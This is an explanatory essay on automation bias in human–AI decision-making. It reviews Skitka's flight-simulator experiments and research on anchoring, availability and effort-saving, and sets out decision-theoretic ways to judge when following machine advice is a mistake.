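# How automation bias combines with anchoring, availability and effort-saving, and how to measure it in human–AI teams

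## Automation bias and the mental shortcuts used to explain it

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to errors when the output is wrong, or when the machine gives no warning of a problem that a person would have found by looking. Researchers first studied it in aviation, where computers monitor the engines, plan routes and raise alarms. The same concern now arises wherever people work with artificial intelligence (AI), including in hospitals and courts. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from the preceding ten years, with 19,774 participants in total.

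The usual explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort and people avoid effort where they can. Some researchers instead blame too much trust in machines. Anchoring and availability, two shortcuts from the wider psychology of judgment, can also leave a person with the same wrong answer, but for different reasons.

### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. The trade publication Aviation Today called it the first study to make that comparison directly. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the procedure in detail.

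Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which was a continuous task that took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had an automated aid, which announced events on the screen and showed which response to make.

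The experimenters told the aided students that the instruments were always right but that the aid was not completely reliable. They then made the aid fail on twelve events. It gave no announcement on six of them and, on the other six, gave an instruction that the map or the gauges contradicted.

An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is following wrong machine advice even though other available information contradicts it. Skitka scored an omission error only when a student did not respond to the event at all, and a commission error when a student followed a wrong instruction from the aid.

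| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

So students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, against 3 percent for students who had to watch for themselves. They followed about 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Only one aided student resisted all six, and 23 percent of the group followed every one. (In her discussion Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 percent, which does not fit her own average of 2.44 misses. The average implies 59 percent, and the 41 percent error rate in Aviation Today agrees with it.)

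In the 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve events where the aid failed. The paper's abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed students with it, but this is true only for those twelve events.

Unaided students missed almost none of the six unannounced events but got about 16 of the 88 ordinary ones wrong. Part of this gap must come from the scoring, which counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event but required the correct button for an ordinary one. This makes comparisons between rows of the table unsound, but the two groups can still be compared because both faced the same rule on the same events.

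Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. A lesson on this rule would have taught them nothing because they already knew it.

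### The definition and its three suspected causes

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in 1996. In their definition, quoted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue is anything the machine presents to a person, such as an alarm or a recommended diagnosis. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort.

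Effort-saving was therefore part of the idea of automation bias from the start. Skitka and colleagues wrote in 1999, in a line that Aviation Today quotes, that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort."

A definition like this has a drawback for experimenters, because it joins a behaviour (following the machine) to a reason for it (avoiding the effort of searching for information), and an error count records only the behaviour. Mosier and Skitka knew that other reasons were possible and, according to Dzindolet and colleagues, proposed three.

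One explanation is that accepting the aid's answer takes less effort than reading four gauges and a map while steering. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that people can save effort to different degrees. At the extreme, a person adopts the machine's answer at once. In milder cases, the person still thinks about the problem but gives the machine's answer too much weight. They cite a 1994 experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

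Another explanation is that people treat the machine as an authority and follow it because they believe it knows better. Such beliefs exist before people have any experience with the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that they would look for a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs with the help of an imperfect aid. Students who expected help from a computer predicted that it would make about 14 errors, while those who expected help from a previous participant predicted about 46.

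High expectations do not always lead to reliance, however. In related experiments, the students recorded their own answer to each photograph before seeing the computer's. Afterwards they chose whether their own answers or the computer's would decide their reward. Even among students who had learned the computer was far more accurate than them, 81 percent chose their own answers.

The last is sharing responsibility with the machine. People work less hard in groups than alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Aviation Today gives the example of people who clap and cheer less loudly in a crowd. Someone who thinks of the computer as a team member may likewise feel that watching the gauges is partly the computer's job.

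The flight-simulator data give some support to both responsibility and authority as causes. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors (0.44 and 0.59). But the students answered these questions after the flights, so the correlations cannot show whether the belief came before the behaviour. Someone who has just spent an hour following a computer may well describe it as accurate and in charge.

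Simple overtrust does not easily explain why the aided students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, because they underestimated its reliability. The aid announced 94 percent of events, and 94 percent of its instructions were correct, but the students put both figures at about 82 percent on average.

Effort-saving is the favoured explanation for the errors measured in this experiment, but the experiment gives it little direct support. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as students without it, and they reported trying just as hard. They also steered no better, though they might have if the aid had freed some of their attention. These results don't refute the explanation, because the questions about effort asked whether students had tried to improve their steering and respond faster, and a student could do both while rarely checking the gauges.

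Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, sort the literature into a "cognitive-heuristic" account, which attributes the bias to saving effort, and an "overtrust" account, which attributes it to belief in the machine. Findings they describe suggest where each might apply. In early work by Skitka and colleagues, where all the facts were in plain view, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people would follow a recommendation that contradicted those facts. The relation was weak in a later study, from 2000. Skitka and colleagues concluded that once information becomes harder to get, vigilance and effort matter much more than belief in the machine's authority. If that is right, two experiments on automation bias could reach opposite conclusions about its cause because one made checking easier.

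None of the three causes is specific to machines. Dzindolet and colleagues would expect people to use advice from another human in the same heuristic way. To draw conclusions about automation in particular, a study needs a comparison with human advice.

### Heuristics, anchoring and availability

Mosier and Skitka took the word "heuristic" from a research tradition that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had made famous in 1974. Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people handle hard questions about probabilities and quantities by replacing them with simpler ones. In their opening example, people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This works because distant objects usually look more blurred, but people overestimate distances in haze, where everything looks blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days.

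As the example also shows, a bias is an error with a predictable direction. Someone who always places hills too far away in fog is biased, rather than just a poor judge of distance, and the bias comes from a rule that works well most of the time. Similarly, following a machine that is right 94 percent of the time is a decent rule, but it produces errors in the other 6 percent of cases, always in favor of the machine's answer.

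Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move toward a previously seen value, even when that value is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in a group that saw the number 10 and 45 percent in a group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

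According to Tversky and Kahneman, anchoring happens because people start from the number in front of them, adjust it in the right direction and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves, by working out part of the answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. Both medians were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

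The wheel is a useful demonstration because participants watched it spin and its number carried no information about the United Nations. Any effect on their estimates must have come from the number alone. Advice from a machine, by contrast, usually carries information. A doctor who moves an estimate towards the output of an accurate AI system may be doing what the evidence warrants, so the movement by itself does not show whether the doctor was anchored or persuaded.

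Anchoring also differs from automation bias, which Mosier and Skitka define as using the machine's cue in place of a search for information. An anchored person may search for information and think about it, but still give an answer too close to the first number.

Availability is judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people listened to a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it contained more names of men or of women. The men were more famous on some lists and the women on others. Each time, the listeners wrongly thought that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous, because those names were easier to recall.

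Availability is less directly connected with machine advice than anchoring is. It might affect how reliable someone thinks a machine is, if one spectacular failure comes to mind more readily than many routine successes. It might also affect how plausible a piece of advice sounds, as when an AI system suggests a diagnosis that a doctor saw last week. Because availability can make people more or less likely to follow the machine, a study that uses it as an explanation has to specify which examples come to mind.

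### Unwilling to think, or unable

The effort-saving explanation draws on a broader idea called the cognitive miser hypothesis, which holds that people avoid mental effort by default and take the least demanding route to an answer. Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor's 1984 textbook *Social Cognition* established the idea in psychology, though Hogg and Vaughan (2010), in *Essentials of social psychology*, credit the phrase "cognitive misers" to a 1980 work by Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. The hypothesis replaced an older view of people as amateur scientists who weigh evidence carefully.

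Much of Fiske and Taylor's original argument about the "cognitive miser" was that people take shortcuts because the mind can process only so much information at once. The word "miser", however, implies that people have enough capacity but are unwilling to use it. Moskowitz (2005), in a later textbook also titled *Social Cognition*, distinguishes the two explanations: people may fall short of careful analysis because their capacity is limited, or because they prefer to think less.

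If people can check a machine's advice but would rather not, rewarding accuracy or penalizing mistakes ought to make them check more. If they have no attention to spare, a reward will achieve little, and the remedy is to reduce their other work. In *Social Cognition evolves*, Fiske and Taylor look back on their move from the cognitive miser view to a "Motivated Tactician" approach, in which goals and motives help determine how people think, so people can be careful when they have a reason to be.

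The evidence does not settle whether people over-rely on automation because they are unable to check it or because they are unwilling to. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others, in which people over-relied on an automated monitor only if they also had two other tasks to do by hand. This suggests that they were unable to check it, but they may also have been unwilling, since each extra task makes glancing at the monitor more of a burden. The same is true of the students in the flight simulator, who could see every gauge but had to work the joystick constantly. Romeo and Conti accept both explanations, attributing some of the bias to limits of attention and working memory and some to a tendency to minimise effort. They add that people also show the bias on single tasks, so a divided workload cannot fully explain it.

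Rewarding accuracy is a fair test of unwillingness to make an effort only where extra effort would lead to a better answer. People were still anchored when Tversky and Kahneman paid them for accuracy, but this does not rule out unwillingness as a cause. Few people know how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and trying harder would not have told them. In the flight simulator, extra effort would have helped, because the correct reading was on the screen.

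### From a wrong answer to its cause

Suppose a clerk asks an AI system what percentage of the claims in a large file lack a signature. The system answers 60 and the clerk reports 60, but the true figure is 35. The clerk may not have opened the file, to save effort, or may have opened it, seen far fewer unsigned claims than expected, and decided that the system's count must be more accurate. The clerk may also have regarded counting as the system's job. If the clerk had reported 50 instead, anchoring could explain the answer, since a person who starts from 60 and adjusts too little ends up between 60 and the true figure. But a person who counts part of the file and averages the result with the system's answer could also end up there. And a clerk who had spent the morning on a notorious batch of unsigned claims might have found 60 percent easy to believe because of that memory.

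Calling all of this "over-reliance" does not help much, and Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term may reflect a misunderstanding of the causes and so lead to ineffective remedies. They observe that the favoured remedies, training and changes of procedure, do not address every cause. For example, an instruction to open the file would help the clerk who skipped it, but not the clerk who read it and still deferred to the computer.

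It is most useful to find out first whether the person looked at the contrary evidence, and Jovchevski and colleagues base their classification on this. In "weak" automation bias, people follow the machine without checking contrary evidence that was easily available. In "strong" automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Eye tracking or a log of which files a person opened can help distinguish the two, although people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

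Skitka instead removed the need to search for information. In a series of written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, she gave participants the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings together, and told them whether each was 99, 80 or 50 percent reliable. If participants still preferred a computer to a more reliable gauge, a failure to seek information could not be the reason.

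Neither method detects anchoring, which can affect even people who have looked at all the available information. To detect it, an experimenter has to show people a number they have no reason to believe, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel.

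## How anchoring, availability and effort-saving can combine when a machine gives advice

A clerk who reports 50 percent after an AI system has answered 60 may be showing both anchoring and effort-saving. The clerk may start from 60, work downward and stop early because each further claim takes time to read. Anchoring could then simply be a form of effort-saving that occurs when the answer is a number. It could also come from the facts that the number brings to mind, in which case working harder might not help.

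### Stopping when another step costs more than it gains

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman call thinking "resource-rational" when it makes the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) applies this idea to estimates such as the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. Many Americans start from 212°F, the boiling point at ordinary altitudes, and adjust downward because they know air pressure is lower on a mountain.

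In Lieder's model, a person begins at the anchor and considers a small random change. If the new value seems more plausible than the current one, the person adopts it. If it seems less plausible, the person adopts it only some of the time. For example, a value half as plausible has a 50 percent chance of being adopted. After enough of these steps, the estimate depends on what the person knows and no longer on the starting point. Statisticians run the same procedure on computers. Lieder does not claim that the brain runs it too, because the main predictions require only that each step removes less error than the one before, which is also true of many other procedures.

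Every step also takes time. If γ is the cost of one step, the best number of steps, t, is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

expected cost of the remaining error + γ × t

The remaining error shrinks quickly at first and then slowly. If a is the anchor, x is the correct value and r is the share of the gap that remains after each step, the average error after t steps is at most (a − x) × rᵗ. The penalty for time spent grows at a steady rate. For a wide range of realistic penalties, Lieder found that it is best to stop long before the anchor's influence has disappeared.

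As a simplified example, suppose an AI system gives an estimate of 80, while everything the person knows points to 40. Each step of thought removes 30 percent of the remaining gap, and the person considers one point of error as bad as one unit of effort.

| Step | Gap before the step | Gain from the step | Estimate after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 12 | 68 |
| 2 | 28 | 8.4 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 5.9 | 53.7 |
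| 4 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 49.6 |

If each step takes 5 units of effort, the person stops after three steps because the fourth isn't worth the effort. That leaves them at 53.7, with 34 percent of the original gap remaining. If each step takes 9 units, only the first is worthwhile, and the person stops at 68 with 70 percent of the gap remaining. Higher stakes lead to more adjustment. If each point of error matters twice as much, the gain from each step doubles, and the person takes three steps even at 9 units each.

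If a step takes more than 12 units of effort, no step is worthwhile and the person reports the machine's advice of 80 unchanged. So in this model, the same process leads people to copy the machine's answer when steps take a lot of effort and to move part of the way from it when they take less. That would make copying, the most extreme form of automation bias, a special case of anchoring, provided that a "step" can include looking something up as well as thinking about it.

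The example unrealistically assumes that the person knows the size of the gap. Anyone who knew that would go straight to 40. In Lieder's model, people decide in advance how many steps to take, choosing a number that works well on average for problems of that kind. The same share of the gap then remains whether the gap is large or small, so a machine that is badly wrong pulls people further from the truth than one that is slightly wrong. This holds only up to a point. Lieder cites a 1994 experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which making an anchor more extreme by a given amount had less effect when the anchor was already unrealistic.

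### Testing the stopping rule

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested the model by penalizing people separately for time and for error. Participants studied a bus timetable and ten past departure times, then predicted when a passenger who reached the stop at a given time would leave. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error.

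In the second of two experiments, participants first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. After exclusions, 43 of the 60 recruits remained. When time was costly and errors were free, they covered 24.5 percent of the distance from the anchor to the correct time. When errors were costly and time was free, they covered 44.4 percent. (The paper's text says that the penalty for errors raised the average from 31.2 to 34.2 percent, but its own figures for the four conditions imply a rise from about 27 to 38 percent.)

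These percentages are an imperfect measure of anchoring. Lieder and colleagues calculated them from how closely the predictions rose with the actual departure times. Even unlimited thought could not have produced a score of 100 percent, because the departure times were partly random. A participant who clicked carelessly to save time would also score low without being drawn to any anchor. The average predictions are better evidence of anchoring, at 12.1 minutes after a high anchor and 10.0 minutes after a low one. If saving effort causes anchoring, that difference should grow when participants have more reason to save time.

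If people adjust step by step from an anchor, those with less time should end up closer to it. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues did not find this in four studies with 898 participants, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* in December 2025. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options so that people could respond faster, anchoring disappeared.

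Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the version of the adjustment model they tested, in which people move away from the anchor in one direction, though they still think adjustment models are the most promising. Lieder's model allows steps in both directions, but it also implies that people with less time stay closer to the anchor, so the results count against it too. A study of AI advice therefore should not assume that a person who stays close to the machine's number is saving effort.

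### The facts that a number brings to mind

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation of anchoring, called selective accessibility. To judge whether an unknown quantity is above or below 65, a person considers whether it might be about 65 and so thinks of facts consistent with that value. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate.

Suppose an AI system estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having pneumonia. The doctor considers whether this could be right and thinks of the fever and cough, but gives less thought to a normal blood test that points the other way. Even after working hard on the case, the doctor may give too high an estimate because the evidence that came to mind was one-sided. More effort might only turn up more evidence for pneumonia.

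Selective accessibility, Strack and Mussweiler's explanation of anchoring, connects anchoring with availability because in both cases people draw a conclusion from an unrepresentative sample of what they know. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with famous names, people judged how many names there were by how easily they could recall them. Selective accessibility depends on which facts people recall, whether or not recalling them feels easy.

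One-sided recall and early stopping could also occur together. In the numerical example, suppose the machine's estimate of 80 brings supporting facts to mind, so the person's knowledge now seems to point to 50 rather than 40. With unlimited time, the person would settle on 50 and be 10 points off. The gap to close is now only 30 points, so the first three steps would gain 9, 6.3 and 4.4 points. If each step takes 5 units of effort, the third isn't worth taking, and the person stops at 64.7, which is 24.7 points off.

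Early stopping alone produced an error of 13.7 points and one-sided recall alone produced 10, for a sum of 23.7. The combined error is slightly larger because the smaller gap made the third step seem not worthwhile. If the person had settled on three steps in advance, the answer would have been 60.3 and the error 20.3, which is less than the sum. So even in a very simple model, how people decide when to stop determines whether two shortcuts reinforce each other or overlap. Researchers therefore have to measure the joint effect directly, because they cannot get it by adding up the results of separate experiments.

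The evidence for selective accessibility is mixed as well. Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate one of its key results, and Bahník (2021) concluded that anchors do not activate examples associated with their value. But Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, recorded people's eye movements and pupil size during estimation tasks and concluded that both processes occur. Their method is appealing because two people can reach the same estimate by thinking in quite different ways.

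### Do rewards weaken anchoring?

If anchoring comes from stopping early, rewarding accuracy should reduce it, but Tversky and Kahneman's payments did not. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later found that rewards increased adjustment when people came up with the anchor themselves, as with the 212°F in the Everest question, but not when the experimenter supplied it. They concluded that people adjust only from their own anchors and that supplied anchors work through some other mechanism. Selective accessibility was an obvious candidate. A machine's advice is a supplied anchor, so if Epley and Gilovich are right, paying people to be accurate would do little to reduce the influence of an AI system's number.

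Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) disagreed, arguing that people given an anchor by an experimenter often don't know whether the correct answer is higher or lower. When they think harder, some move up and others move down, so the average stays roughly the same. The Everest question doesn't have this problem because people know to go lower. In experiments by Simmons and colleagues, rewards increased adjustment from both kinds of anchor, but only when people knew which way to adjust.

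The bus experiment supports Simmons and colleagues, since the experimenters supplied the anchors and participants still adjusted more when errors were costly. Lieder also argues that a single process can explain why rewards seemed to increase adjustment from anchors people generated themselves but not from anchors supplied by experimenters. People tend to know less about the quantities for which experimenters supply anchors. If a wide range of values seems about equally plausible, extra adjustment steps mostly move the estimate back and forth, so rewarding people for taking more steps has little effect.

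Later replications raise doubts about the experiments that began the dispute. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's 2006 studies. One failed, because warning people about the bias did not affect how far they adjusted from their own anchors. The other had mixed results. Anchoring was robust, but it did not depend on warnings, on whether people had a second mental task, or on their need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. All three factors should matter if effort controls anchoring, though neither replication settles the question about payment.

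If rewarding accuracy doesn't change how far people adjust from an AI system's estimate, the result is hard to interpret. The estimate may have made participants think mainly of evidence that supported it, or they may have been willing to adjust but not known in which direction. Researchers could test this by telling all participants that the system tends to estimate too high, then rewarding only half of them for accuracy. If the rewarded half adjusts further than the other half, people had been stopping early. Both groups need the same warning because it could also reduce their trust in the system.

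### Looking without taking in

A person can also follow wrong advice because of limited attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey compared research on automation bias with research on complacency. In this field, complacency means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine is in control than when they do the task by hand.

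Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and they concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In their model, the two problems overlap, attention is central to both, and both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues report, for example, that automation bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

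This interaction could strengthen over time. If a machine is nearly always right, a person who skips a check usually suffers no consequences and so has less reason to check next time. Effort-saving would then become a habit, and the person might stop paying attention to the evidence even when it's in plain view.

A pilot who looks at a gauge and still follows a wrong instruction may not have registered the reading, or may have noticed it and given it too little weight. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey thought there was too little evidence to say which usually happens. Asking people afterwards what the gauge showed would help, since someone who remembers the reading cannot have missed it. It is best to ask immediately, because someone who doesn't remember the reading may have noticed it and then forgotten.

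A machine's advice can also take attention away from a task when no one relies on it. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) traced several routes to omission errors, using their study of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Software set to mark more of the cancers will usually mark more harmless areas too. Radiologists want to explain each mark, which leaves less time and attention for searching the rest of the image, so they could miss a cancer even if they did not trust the software at all.

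In another of these routes, the radiologist becomes less cautious about borderline cases. Instead of recalling a woman for further tests because of a slightly suspicious feature, as they might without the software, they wait to see whether the software marks the feature and do nothing if it doesn't. Alberdi and colleagues found that the software could make decisions worse even among users who said they mistrusted it. So an omission error alone is weak evidence of either effort-saving or trust.

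### Saving effort or trusting too much

Jovchevski and colleagues contrast the cognitive-heuristic and overtrust accounts of automation bias, and think the two roughly follow a disagreement among philosophers about what a bias is. Some philosophers treat biases as assumptions that help people reach a conclusion when the evidence leaves several open, and such assumptions may be useful and even necessary. Others define a bias as a systematic departure from some standard of correctness. The resource-rational view of anchoring fits the first definition, and Lieder and colleagues suggest that the anchoring "bias" may not be a cognitive bias.

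The two accounts imply different remedies. Putting the contrary evidence next to the machine's advice should help people who are saving effort, but not people who have already read that evidence and still think the machine is more likely to be right.

Trust and effort-saving can also work together, because trust affects how useful a check seems. Suppose that an uncorrected mistake does 100 units of harm, and that a check always reveals the mistake but takes effort equivalent to 10 units. Someone who thinks the machine is wrong 18 percent of the time expects a check to prevent 18 units of harm on average, so checking is worth the effort. Someone who thinks it is wrong 6 percent of the time expects a check to prevent only 6 units. The second person will skip the check even if both dislike effort equally.

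The aid in Skitka's flight simulator had an error rate of 6 percent, but the students believed it was about 18 percent. If they had weighed the effort of checking against the benefits, they should have checked more often than the aid's record warranted, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Perhaps checking took a lot of effort because they were busy steering, or perhaps they never weighed the two.

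A link between trust and reliance does not rule out effort-saving. People who trust a machine may follow it because they think checking it isn't worth the effort. To show that trust alone leads to reliance, researchers need cases like Skitka's written scenarios, where finding the contrary evidence took no effort.

The form of the answer also affects what an experimenter can learn. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) distinguishes adjusting from an AI system's answer from deferring to the system. In a task with only two answers, such as whether a student will pass or fail, the experimenter sees only whether the person disagreed with the AI. Someone who started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little looks the same as someone who deferred. A numerical answer, such as the clerk's 50 percent, also shows how far the person moved from the AI's answer.

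### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters cannot observe a mental shortcut directly, but they can test for it by changing one feature of a task and seeing whether people follow wrong advice less often. They can make checking easier by placing the evidence next to the advice. They can also say that the same advice came from a person instead of an AI system, ask people for their own answer before showing the advice, reward accuracy, or let people see the machine make an obvious mistake.

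No single experimental change separates all the explanations. Rewards may have little effect either because people trust the machine too much or because its number has brought one-sided evidence to mind. Someone who is convinced the machine is more accurate might even follow it more closely when money is at stake. Changing the stated source of the advice is more informative, because trust depends on who or what people think is giving the advice, while a number should anchor them whatever its source.

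Asking people to answer before they see the machine's advice can also anchor them to their own answer, so that they adjust too little towards the advice even when it is right. Under several of the explanations, people should rely less on the machine after seeing it make a mistake, because the mistake is evidence about its accuracy. To test availability in particular, an experimenter should compare a memorable mistake with a less memorable one that is equally informative.

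The table gives the expected effect of each change on how often, or how far, people follow wrong advice. Each row assumes that only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Checking is cheaper | The label changes but the advice does not | People answer before seeing the advice | Accuracy earns a reward | The machine has just made a visible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort-saving: people skip the check | Much less following | No change if both sources seem equally accurate | Less following, since they have already done the work | Less following | Less following, because a check seems more worthwhile |
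| Anchoring through early stopping | Weaker pull if further thought also becomes easier | No change, even if the number is random | Weaker pull from the advice, but some pull from their own answer | Weaker pull if they know which way to adjust | No change |
| Anchoring through one-sided recall | Little change | No change | Weaker pull, since other facts came to mind first | Little change | Little change |
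| Availability of the machine's past mistakes | Little change | Change if the new label brings different mistakes to mind | Little change | Little change | Much less following, especially after a memorable mistake |
| Overtrust | Little change | More following of the source they trust more | Little change: they give up correct answers | Little change, or more following | Less following |
| Inattention: people look without taking in | Little change unless they also have less other work | Change only if trust affects attention | Less following if they took in the evidence first | Less following if they have attention to spare | Less following, because they look more carefully |

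## When following machine advice is a mistake

Evidence that people followed wrong advice doesn't by itself show that they were wrong to follow it. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives an 80 percent chance of rain has decided well, even if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use a similar example to argue that researchers should compare each decision with the best one available given what the person knew, not with what happened afterwards. Researchers need this benchmark before they can call people biased.

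To find the best decision, participants need to know how likely each answer is to be correct, how well the advice predicts the correct answer and how the experimenters will score their decisions. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In the other 29, a participant who looks biased may have made a reasonable guess about something the experimenters never explained.

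Many researchers judge reliance simply by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are easy to count, but people usually can't tell at the time whether the advice is correct. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead look only at cases where the person and the machine disagree, and ask how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would side with the machine. Siding with it more often than that is over-reliance, and siding with it less often is under-reliance.

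### When the person and the machine disagree

Take a task with two equally likely answers, where the person answers before seeing the machine's advice. The person is right 70 percent of the time and the machine 85 percent, whichever answer is correct. Their errors are independent, which means that the machine is no more likely to fail on the cases the person gets wrong. Out of 1,000 cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
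|---|---|---|
| Person right | 595 | 105 |
| Person wrong | 255 | 45 |

Since there are only two answers, the person and the machine disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 360 cases. The chance that the machine is the one that is right is

0.255 / (0.255 + 0.105) = 0.71

So a person who knows only the two accuracies should switch to the machine's answer. If the machine were right only 55 percent of the time, the chance that it is right when the two disagree would be 0.165 / (0.165 + 0.315), or 34 percent, and the person should keep their own answer.

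With the 85 percent machine, always following the advice gives 850 correct answers, never following it gives 700, and tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 775. Always following is the best policy that treats all disagreements alike, but it also replaces a correct first answer with an error in all 105 cases where the person was right and the machine was wrong. A researcher who looked only at those cases would find that the person followed wrong advice every time, and might diagnose severe automation bias in someone who was using the best policy of this kind.

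The two standards can also give different results on real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Their published rates imply that, in every 100 cases, people went against correct advice about 21 times and wrong advice about 10 times. They were right in about 64 cases and would have been right in 75 if they had always accepted the advice.

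Some participants also saw the system's separate ratings of the car's photographs and specifications. They accepted correct advice more often than the others and rejected wrong advice less often (36 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent). The lower rejection rate looks like more over-reliance, but their overall accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

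### Shared errors, private knowledge and unequal costs

People and machines often find the same cases hard, so their errors are rarely independent. In the next table, the accuracies stay at 70 and 85 percent, and only the number of cases that both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong, of 1,000 cases | Disagreements | Machine right when they disagree | Correct answers if the person always picked the right side |
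|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 67% | 1,000 |
| 45 (independent errors) | 360 | 71% | 955 |
| 100 | 250 | 80% | 900 |
| 150 | 150 | 100% | 850 |

In every row, the machine is right in most of the cases where it and the person disagree. When there are only two possible answers, this must be true of whichever is more accurate overall, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their accuracy. The more their mistakes overlap, the less the person could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case. In the bottom row, the person makes every mistake the machine makes, and so cannot correct any of them.

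*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions that errors must meet for a person and a model to do better together than either does alone. These conditions are strict, and current models did not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting tasks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people helped little.

Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the person and the machine agree, they are right 93 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 87 percent if they share 100 errors. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who may overlook such overlap. Combining the worker's and the AI's judgments can improve on both, make things worse or add nothing to using the AI alone, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps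 with the worker's.

The used-car experiment suggests that people give too much weight to agreement between ratings. The same model produced both the photograph rating and the specification rating, and Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the ratings matched. Yet when participants could see that the ratings matched, they rejected only 25 percent of wrong advice, compared with 37.5 percent when the ratings were hidden.

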